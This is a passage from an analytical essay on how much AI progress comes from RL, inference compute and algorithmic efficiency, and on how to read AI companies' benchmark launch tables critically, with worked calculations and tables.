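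Whether RL is worth the money at that rate depends on how much people use the model. Suppose the developer with the $100 million pretraining run also spends $100 million a year on answering questions. Tripling the length of the reasoning would cost another $200 million a year. The developer could get the same gain from RL for a single payment of $9 million, $90 million or $900 million, depending on how much RL it had already done. Either of the first two would cost less than one year of longer reasoning. At $900 million, RL would be cheaper only if the model stayed in service for more than four and a half years, or less if demand grew. Ord concluded in November 2025 that the leading companies could make perhaps one or two more cheap jumps in RL.

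Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining. This figure is much less certain because it combines the AIME slopes with older estimates of how inference trades off against training.

The most common reply is that Ord measured the RL methods of 2024 and 2025, and companies have a strong incentive to invent better ones. The evidence partly supports this. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by changing the method, and xAI reported its sixfold gain in efficiency within one generation. Newer hardware also helps. An Nvidia GB200 rack has 13 terabytes of fast memory, compared with 1.1 terabytes for a server of eight H200 chips, so its chips can work more efficiently while a large model generates its attempts.

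The evidence for the exchange rate is also limited. The slopes come from one competition and one company's models. Ord adds that GPT-5 matches o3 with a third of the tokens, which would fit the exchange rate if GPT-5 had ten times the RL. But this isn't a further test, because Ord inferred the tenfold figure from the pattern and had no disclosure from OpenAI.

RL also teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, according to Ord, who estimates that one of Anthropic's early reasoning models could use about 30 times as many tokens productively as the base model it likely came from. A comparison at equal reasoning length leaves out this benefit, which may be RL's largest.

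GPT-6.2 Astra is far more capable than o3, but this doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell sharply in the meantime.

### More reasoning from an unchanged model

A company can raise a model's score without further training by using more compute when the model answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning, so it can work through more steps and correct mistakes. In parallel scaling, the model makes several separate attempts and the system picks one answer, for example by majority vote.

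Parallel attempts can make a model much more likely to solve a problem. If it has a 20% chance of solving a certain problem, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. To benefit fully, the system must recognize the right answer, which is easy when a program can test each answer but hard when the task is to write a legal opinion. With a 20% success rate, a majority vote would probably fail if the model kept making the same mistake.

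The price of these gains rises with every question. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists Grok 4's launch price as $15 per million output tokens. Combining this with Ord's figure of 30 points per tenfold increase gives an idea of the cost for a single model:

| Reasoning per problem | Score | Cost per problem | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 20% | $0.015 | $0.075 |
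| 10,000 tokens | 50% | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| 100,000 tokens | 80% | $1.50 | $1.88 |

The score has quadrupled, but each correct answer costs 25 times as much. That may still be much cheaper than paying a mathematician, but it's poor value for someone who wants help with an email.

Many models and tests show a slope like this, according to Ord, though some scores level off below 80%. The gain can be small on broader measures. OpenAI's o3-pro, which the company describes as a version of o3 designed to think longer, scores 148.8 on Epoch AI's index, two points above o3. GPT-5 Pro also spends more compute on each answer than GPT-5, but scores only 0.3 points higher. Both differences are within the margin of error.

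A developer can also use RL to shorten a model's reasoning. Meta penalized Muse Spark during RL for using too many tokens. The blog monkfrom.earth reports that the model used 58 million output tokens to complete one large set of benchmarks, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the benefit of extra RL is then lower running costs, which a table of scores doesn't show.

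### How extra reasoning passes for better training

By Ord's slopes, ten times more RL compute and ten times more reasoning would together add about 46 points on AIME, 30 of them from the reasoning. A reader who knew only that OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times the RL compute would credit all 46 to training.

xAI's launch page invites this mistake. Its best-known result was 50.7% on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Grok 4 Heavy achieved it, a version that considers several hypotheses in parallel and cost $300 a month at launch, compared with $30 for the ordinary Grok 4. The page explains the parallel reasoning, but the sentence that reports the score credits "scaled reinforcement learning and native tool use".

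Separating the two effects requires comparing the models at the same reasoning budget. Suppose the old model scored 40% with 10,000 tokens per problem and the new one scores 70% with 50,000. If the old model gains 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, it would have scored about 61% with 50,000. Longer reasoning then accounts for about 21 points of the new model's 30-point lead, and better training for the other nine. The calculation requires the old model's score at two or more budgets, because the gain from extra tokens varies from test to test.

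### Questions for a company that claims a tenfold increase

- **How large was RL before, compared with pretraining?** The company should also make clear whether it is comparing the new model with its own last one or with a guess about a rival.
- **What is the unit?** Meta's chart counts training steps, Cheng and colleagues used GPU-hours and Shen and colleagues used FLOP. A step takes more compute when the model writes longer attempts, so ten times the steps can be much more than ten times the FLOP.
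- **Where did the extra compute go?** *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a developer can spend it on more attempts, longer attempts, more updates to the model, a larger number of adjustable parameters or better grading. A company that switches from a simple answer checker to a large grading model could use far more compute without giving its model any more practice.
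- **Did the company also change the base model or the problems?** *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the results of RL depend on how the two fit together as well as on total compute. Ten passes over the same problems are unlikely to teach as much as ten times as many good problems.
- **Did the model improve at anything it hadn't practiced?** Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same RL on math. Both got better at math, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.
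- **How many tokens and attempts did each score take, and what did they cost?** If the old model had a smaller budget, the company should show what it scores with the new one.
- **Which customers get that setting?** A score from a $300 subscription is little use for judging the $30 one.

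## Separating compute from better training methods

A new model's scores reflect better training methods as well as extra compute. Analysts use a quantity called effective compute to try to estimate how much each contributed.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency over a reference method. Suppose a company used 3e25 FLOP to train its previous model and 3e26 to train its new one, and its new method needs only a third as much compute as the old one to reach a given result. The new model's effective compute is 3 × 3e26, or 9e26 FLOP, which is what the old method would have needed to produce an equally good model. The company could truthfully advertise either ten times the compute or thirty times the effective compute.

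Because the two factors multiply, one has to compare them on a log scale:

compute's share = ln(growth in compute) / (ln(growth in compute) + ln(growth in efficiency))

If compute grows 4.5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 13.5 times a year. Using natural logarithms, compute's share of that growth is 1.50 / (1.50 + 1.10), or 58%. Using the growth factors themselves, its share would depend on the period. It would be 4.5 / (4.5 + 3), or 60%, after one year and 1,845 / (1,845 + 243), or 88%, after five.

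At these rates effective compute grows tenfold in less than 11 months, compared with about 18 for training compute alone.

### How far the split moves

Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency vary. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind thinks training algorithms became 3 to 6 times more efficient each year over the past decade. Magic cites a smaller gain of 2.5 times between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released roughly a year apart. The table shows compute's share of the growth at these rates. Its last column is for a company whose training runs grow more slowly than the industry's.

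| Growth in efficiency per year | Compute's share if compute grows 4.5× a year | Compute's share if compute grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 62% | 43% |
| 3× | 58% | 39% |
| 6× | 46% | 28% |

Ryan Greenblatt guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, a 60% share requires efficiency to grow 9.5 times a year, and an 80% share requires about 400 times, which is hard to believe. If a company only doubles its training compute each year, the required gains are 2.8 and 16 times, which are much easier to believe.

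Outsiders also count some software improvements as growth in compute rather than efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that this happens when engineers work to keep utilization steady as clusters grow. For example, if utilization on a larger cluster would have fallen from 40% to 20% without new software, that software doubled the useful compute. An outsider who sees 40% both before and after will attribute that gain to the chips.

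The choice of performance measure matters even more. Most earlier research used prediction error, which misses the gains from RL and long reasoning. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) therefore defines effective compute by how a panel of experts would judge the relative economic value of different models. The panel is hypothetical, so there are no results to look up.

The best-known measurements are also rather old. A researcher replying in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* notes that both his team's study and Epoch AI's cover only 2012 to mid-2023. They leave out RL and several recent advances in pretraining, such as the Muon optimizer. A threefold annual gain is a reasonable starting point, but it may be quite wrong for 2026.

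### Magic's fiftyfold claim

Magic claims a much larger gain. In September 2026 it announced that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, for roughly $500,000. It says the run used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, or about 1.5e23 FLOP, which implies about 7.5e24 FLOP for DeepSeek's model.

To get this figure, Magic fitted a scaling law to the losses of its own runs on text kept out of training. It then measured the losses of several open-weight base models on the same text and used the scaling law to find how much compute its recipe would need to match each one. The multiple is the other model's training compute divided by that amount. Magic measured all the losses in bits per byte.

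| Test text | Against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Against Kimi K2 | Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 31× | 47× |
| Research papers | 45× | 41× | 35× |
| Computer science papers | 120× | 108× | 69× |
| Math papers | 21× | 16× | 22× |
| Solutions to math problems | 127× | 58× | 15× |

So "fifty times" is a typical value from a wide range. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the multiple for math solutions is six times the multiple for math papers. One possible reason is that Magic generated the solutions with Kimi K3 and kept the correct ones. A base model that had seen a lot of similar AI-written reasoning would predict the solutions well without necessarily being much better at math.

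Magic made all the measurements of its own model, and no outside organization has confirmed the model's loss or the amount of compute used to train it. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, checked the probabilities that the rival models assigned to the test text. This check was useful because Magic had found faults in some of the public software for running those models, which could have made them look worse than they were. Magic also removed any test document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data.

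The multiple is very sensitive to small differences in loss. On private code, Magic's loss fell by only 0.008 bits per byte between its runs of about 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP. If DeepSeek's loss had been 2% lower, at 0.198 instead of 0.202, Magic would have needed about three times as much compute to match it, and the multiple would have fallen from 48 to about 15. The test text could easily favor Magic by that much, since some of the code is Magic's own. The company also aims its training at coding and AI research, and gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sports. Part of the advantage may come from this specialization, which would still benefit someone who wants a coding model but wouldn't be a fiftyfold improvement in training models for general use.

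The gain over the best current methods is probably smaller too. Magic reports that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark seem to be 2.5 and 3.3 times more efficient than Kimi K2. If those figures are comparable with its own, its advantage on private code is about 12 times over Kimi K3 and 9 times over Muse Spark. Magic couldn't test the base models behind Claude, GPT or Gemini, and their developers may well have found many of the same improvements.

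A fifty-fold gain is easier to explain if it comes from many small steps. Magic attributes its progress to tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Thirty changes that each reduced the compute needed by 12% would together reduce it 46-fold.

Even if every measurement is right, prediction error can't show how much the methods help. Magic compared only base models, and nobody has published results for its model and DeepSeek's after the same later training. The count of operations also leaves out the experiments that produced the recipe and any compute that other models used to prepare the data. I would be surprised if a fair test on finished models gave a multiple of exactly fifty, but Magic's title claims only "more than ten times", which every multiple in the table supports.

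### The case that methods now lead

On December 4, Anthropic disclosed that most of its Claude models from 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish argued at the time that compute is a less accurate measure of progress at the frontier than people expect, and that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. He thinks progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

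An older statement from Anthropic, reproduced by Willison (2025), gives this some support. The company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. More than a year later, most of its new models were still below that line, and its AECI scores had risen greatly. But 1e26 is only an upper limit. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts at 1.1e25, so a 2026 model with 9e25 could have had about eight times the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

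The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on interviews with about 15 employees and internal data from August to October, including training compute and the scores of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

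This finding is about acceleration, so training compute could still be contributing as much each year as before. For a rough calculation, suppose that Anthropic's training compute had been growing 4.5 times a year and its efficiency 3 times, and that AECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast while compute growth stayed the same, efficiency would have to grow about 31 times a year, and compute's share of the improvement would fall from 58% to 30%. At the bottom of METR's interval, efficiency would grow 11 times a year and compute's share would be 39%. These efficiency gains look too large for pretraining methods alone, but "efficiency" here also includes better RL and better use of long reasoning.

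METR's figure warrants caution. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index could overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration is also clearer in unreleased models than in public ones. METR concedes, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that causes other than AI-assisted research probably played a large role in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

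Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give competitors a roadmap for going faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, and it also suggests that Anthropic considers its methods very valuable.

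The earlier acceleration, in 2024, shows why it is risky to credit a single cause. Epoch AI found that two separate trends fitted its data best across three measures of capability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. But heavier use of RL, long reasoning before an answer and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months. Some of the improvement that could be attributed to a better training method came from using more compute for RL and inference.

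### The case that compute still leads

In October 2026, Google DeepMind gave a different explanation for its own progress. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The company's internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon itself scored above the trend. The company attributed this to greater investment and more computing power rather than to faster research with AI, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

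This supports the view that compute still matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. Google DeepMind was ruling out acceleration by AI, but its human researchers may also have improved the methods, and "investment" could include their salaries. The company didn't say how much compute Argon took, so outsiders can't test the explanation.

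Google DeepMind and METR could both be right, because they studied different companies. Greenblatt guessed in April that AI tools were speeding up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and much less at Google DeepMind.

A more general argument for compute is that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale. Researchers found this pattern when they tried to account for the improvements from 2012 to 2023. The usual example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over earlier recurrent networks grew as models got larger.

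A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that with an old method the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−0.12, where C is training compute, and with a new method in proportion to C^−0.15. Suppose also that the two methods perform equally well at 1e20 FLOP. To match the new method at a larger scale, the old one needs more compute by a factor of (C / 1e20)^0.25:

| Compute used with the new method | Gain in efficiency |
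|---|---|
| 1e20 FLOP | none |
| 1e22 FLOP | 3.2× |
| 1e24 FLOP | 10× |
| 1e26 FLOP | 32× |

The method is the same in every row. If a company adopted it and increased its training compute from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP, the measured efficiency gain would grow tenfold. The standard formula for effective compute would attribute that growth to algorithms, even though it would not have happened without the extra compute. The formula assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. When that is false, the gain can't be cleanly divided between algorithms and compute.

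On the other hand, Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. A company that measures efficiency only in small experiments can therefore overestimate or underestimate its gains.

### Large research budgets and modest training runs

Finding better methods also takes compute. Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, so the training runs that produced its released models were a minor part of the total.

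Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1e26 FLOP. It first tests 500 ideas in runs 1% of that size, which takes 5e26 FLOP. Because results from small models can mislead, it then tests the best 20 again at 10% of the size, using another 2e26. The experiments take seven times as much compute as the final run. If the company later doubles the number of ideas it tests at each stage, it needs almost twice as much compute overall, even though the final run stays the same size.

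Anthropic's hardware suggests a similar pattern. Greenblatt later lowered his guess for Claude Mythos from 1e27 FLOP to perhaps 5e26, assuming that Anthropic used a third of Amazon's Rainier data center for three months at 30% utilization. Rainier had about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips in November 2025. At the same utilization, the whole site could perform about 6e27 FLOP in a year. A run of 1e26 FLOP would use less than 2% of that, and a run of 5e26 about 8%. The rest would be available for experiments, RL, synthetic data and customers.

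This complicates the case that methods now lead, because a company can buy better methods partly with compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model originally from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. If research compute stays the same, labor has to become 3.2 times as productive to make progress 1.9 times as fast. If research compute grows in step with labor, each needs to grow only by a factor of 1.9, and compute accounts for 45% of the speedup. Applying this split to METR's estimate would reduce the share of the acceleration due to AI labor from 80% to 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI labor's share is below half.

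Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is the weak point of the argument. A company whose researchers can suddenly test far more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips, but chips may be scarce. METR's statement about training compute doesn't show whether research compute grew, since compute for experiments can grow while the largest training run does not.

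The same formula shows why a tenfold increase in a company's chips can matter even if the company never trains a model ten times as large. With the same amount of labor, ten times the research compute would make software progress 2.8 times as fast.

### What evidence would separate the two

A company could measure the two effects directly with four training runs: the old and new methods, each with the old and new amounts of compute. All four models would need the same later training, including RL, and the same reasoning budget in the tests. These scores are invented:

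| | Old compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 140 | 146 |
| New method | 149 | 158 |

Compute alone adds 6 points and the new method alone adds 9. Together they add 18, so 3 of those points require both. Assigning those 3 points to either cause would be arbitrary, and a careful company would report them separately.

No company is likely to pay for the full experiment, because training a model with an outdated method and ten times the compute costs as much as training the new model. A company can get a good approximation by training smaller models of several sizes with both methods and comparing the two curves. If the gap in compute stays the same across sizes, it is reasonable to divide the improvement into compute and efficiency in the usual way. If the gap widens with size, the benefit of the method depends on scale. Magic published a curve for its own recipe but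 had only single finished models from its rivals, so its data can't show whether its advantage would hold for a much larger run.

Outsiders could improve their estimates with less than this. The most useful figures would be a company's yearly FLOP for pretraining, RL and experiments, and test scores at a fixed reasoning budget. Anthropic gave METR historical data on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, so at least one outside organization has seen much of what is needed.

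OpenAI said in September that it would hold back further scaling. Doing so may provide a natural experiment. If its models' scores keep rising as fast as before while its largest training runs stay the same size, larger runs can't be the reason. Crediting better ideas alone would also require knowing that OpenAI had not greatly increased its compute for experiments.

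## Reading the benchmark table published with a new model

The public usually learns how good a new model is from a table of benchmark scores on the company's launch page. The scores are mostly accurate, but the company chooses the tests, the test setups and the rival models to compare against, and those choices can make a narrow lead look wide.

### Which tests the company chose

OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows. Claude Fable 5.1, its closest rival at the time, has a score in 17 of them, and Astra beats it in 15. One of the two exceptions is the Intelligence Index, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Fable 5.1 led that index by 65.7 to 61.2. Which model looks better therefore depends on whether a reader counts rows or looks only at the index.

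Some of the blanks have good explanations. Several tests are internal to OpenAI, and the Fable models refused most of the questions on three life-science tests.

A benchmark left out of a table is harder to notice than a blank cell. Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all 38 rows of its launch table that have a score for both. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 with a nine-row table, which ASCII.jp's *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表 40％低コストになり、OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」を一部で上回る* reproduces. In its row for GDPval-AA v2.1, which compares models' work on tasks from 44 occupations, Astra has a rating of 1542 and Sol has 1588. If the ratings work as they do in chess, Sol's work would win about 57% of the time.

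OpenAI created the original GDPval, and Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* shows that the company used it to promote GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026. Astra's table contains no version of it. The reason may be harmless, since Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA from its index in October. Still, it's worth checking whether a new launch table omits any test from the company's last one.

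Astra also won two rows of Anthropic's table, AutomationBench by 41.4% to 40.0% and Terminal-Bench-Science by 64.6% to 58.7%. A table is more believable when it includes some losses.

Outside testers have to choose tests too. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Artificial Analysis published three versions of its index within about a week of Astra's release. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 in one version and by 57 to 55 in the next, and they tied at 53 in the last. Only the tests had changed. In the fifth edition, from late October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the top score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Moonshot could truthfully advertise first place by citing that test alone, although its model scores 46 on the whole index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5.

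### Whether the test setups match

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 99.9%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own test software with two settings changed. The footnote is attached only to Astra's score, so the other two presumably come from the standard setup.

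ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
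| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory mattered much more than reasoning effort here. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra did better in the adapted setup than at maximum effort in the standard one.

Both numbers are correct. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, argues that the standard setup is the right one for comparing companies because every model gets the same minimal interface. The adapted setup measures how well Astra performs with features OpenAI built for it, which is closer to what a customer would get. But it is a mistake to compare one model's score in the adapted setup with another's in the standard setup. Astra leads Opus 5 by about 33 points in the standard setup and by about 70 in OpenAI's table, which mixes the two.

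OpenAI knew how much the setup mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tripling applies to the 7.8% in the launch table, Sol would have scored roughly 23% in the adapted setup. Astra's improvement over Sol is very large with either score.

Similar problems affect tests of programming. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) shows two sets of scores for Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Claude Mythos 5 scores 84.3% in OpenAI's figures, 4.5 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and 88.0% in Anthropic's test setup, 0.8 points behind. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which changing the software that runs the agent moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by up to 11 points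 for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking.

A model's benchmark score can even depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran the open-weight GLM-4.6 through 15 providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored around 80% with some providers and under 40% with others, because of faults such as empty or cut-off answers.

AI companies also let customers choose the reasoning budget, typically from low to max effort. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 at 35 on its index at low effort and 58 at max effort, which cost ten times as much per task.

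IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) points out that the launch table for Opus 5.5 compares models at different effort settings. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% at xhigh effort, the setting below max, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% at high, one step lower. The mismatch probably didn't disadvantage Astra. OpenAI reports the same 57.9% in its own table and describes its scores there as the best at any effort, so more reasoning evidently didn't raise Astra's score. Mismatched settings are a good reason to look further, but in this case the 8.5-point lead holds.

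Mismatched settings can also exaggerate how cheap a model is. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it claimed that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra ran at xhigh and Fable at max. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI made Fable look expensive by using its top setting for no obvious reason. He adds that on the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 leads at max but ties with Astra at xhigh. A buyer would learn more from the price of each model at equal scores.

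The two models were also graded on slightly different sets of tasks. Astra's score covers all 122, while Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model. If Fable averaged 60% on the 113, even full marks on the other nine would have raised its score by only three points.

### How many attempts count

In February 2025, xAI published a chart of Grok 3's results on the 2025 edition of the AIME math competition. The bars for Grok 3's reasoning models had a lighter section at the top, which showed the score when a model answered each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer. The bar for OpenAI's o3-mini-high had no such section, although that model could have used the same method. With one attempt per problem, o3-mini-high scored higher than Grok 3. OpenAI employees called the chart misleading. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that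 OpenAI had published similar charts. Those charts compared only OpenAI's own models.

Voting, which means taking the most common answer from several attempts, can raise a model's score a great deal without further training. Suppose a model gets half of the problems right 90% of the time and the other half right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered. With one attempt per problem, it scores 65% on average. With 64 attempts, the right answer will nearly always be the most common one, even on the harder half, so the score approaches 100%.

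Companies count attempts in at least three other ways. For a model with an 80% chance of success on every task, and independent attempts, the results would be:

| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| The only attempt succeeds | 80% |
| At least one of four attempts succeeds | 99.8% |
| All five attempts succeed | 33% |

Astra's launch page gives two scores for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had the same chance of solving every task, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. It evidently failed repeatedly on the same tasks, so extra attempts helped fairly little.

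The strictest count, which credits a question only if the model answers it correctly on every attempt, is rarer in advertising, but OpenAI used it for GPT-6.2 Astra. On a test of questions about spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. This score can't be compared with a rival's average over single attempts, because the same model would nearly always score higher on that average. The strict count is probably more useful to someone who needs a reliable assistant.

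### Whether the test is nearly used up, or leaked

GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leading models. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 96.0% on it and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%. The test has 198 questions, so the difference is one or two answers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scores 57.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 19.1%.

An index made partly of such tests can hide a large improvement. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.3 points in the version of the Artificial Analysis index that OpenAI published at launch. Artificial Analysis then dropped GPQA Diamond from the index and added harder tests, and about a week later the lead was six points, 53 to 47.

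A tester can also widen a gap by removing easy questions. For its October index, Artificial Analysis started with 70 research-level physics questions and removed the 30 that seven frontier models had answered correctly on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would have answered the 30 removed questions correctly, they would have scored about 84% and 78% on the full set. In that case, removing the questions nearly doubled the gap, from 6 points to 11, without changing either model's answers.

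The gap between open-weight and closed models grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis moved to the October version of its index. The share of the index that rests on private questions or answers also rose, from 45% to 60%. The wider gap could mean that the open-weight models had seen the public tests in training, but harder tests can also widen the gap, and Artificial Analysis doesn't attribute the change to leaks.

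When a model has seen the answers in training, its score measures memory as well as skill. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The flaws are old and public, so descriptions of them could easily be in the training data. To reduce this risk, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine from the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new version. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when OpenAI loosened a limit on the number of turns.

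The missing 61 points may have causes other than memory. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, and the new targets may just be harder. The fresh test does confirm that Astra is much better than Sol, since neither could have memorized the answers. Newly written or private questions are the best protection against leaks, though outsiders can't inspect the questions for mistakes.

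Leaks can also happen during the test. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may find the test's original dataset or pages that reprint parts of it.

### Who ran the test, and on which model

OpenAI reported Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores of 82.7% for GPT-5.5 and 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. The independent tester Vals AI ran both models in one common setup, and its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) lists 73.2% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 still leads, but by less than 5 points instead of 13. Almost all of the change comes from GPT-5.5's lower score, which suggests that OpenAI used a setup that suited its own model particularly well.

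Companies don't always favor themselves, however. The launch tables for Astra and Opus 5.5 have several tests in common, and they disagree in an unexpected direction:

| Model and test | OpenAI's table | Anthropic's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 18.1% | 28.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 55.8% |

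In the first two rows, each company reports a higher score for its rival's model than the rival does. Different effort settings or versions of the test could explain this. Readers should still treat differences of a few points between tables as noise.

In *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026), Andreas Maier complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the launch page for Opus 5.5, because the company controls how the hosted model runs and customers can't observe it. This is fair on launch day, but outsiders can later at least test the model Anthropic sells. Artificial Analysis measured Opus 5.5 at 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Astra at 63%, within two points of Anthropic's figures. The test has 70 tasks, so even the four-point gap between the two models is only about three tasks.

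Independent testing doesn't help if the company submits a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta announced that its open-weight Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That put it in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the entry was an "experimental chat version" optimized for conversation. It wrote long, cheerful answers full of emojis, which voters liked. The downloadable version entered the leaderboard a few days later, in around 32nd place. LMArena said that Meta had not followed the leaderboard's policy as expected, and changed the rules. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained the models on test questions.

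Current tables have a milder version of this problem. OpenAI ran Astra on the cybersecurity tests without the safeguards in the version customers get. On two tests, OpenAI's figures for Fable come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. Such scores are useful for judging danger, but a customer who asks the released Astra to write an attack on a software flaw will get a refusal.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

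An average of many tests reduces the effect of any single choice, but a simple average has a flaw: it changes whenever someone adds or removes a test. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses a statistical model instead. Each AI model has an ability A, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

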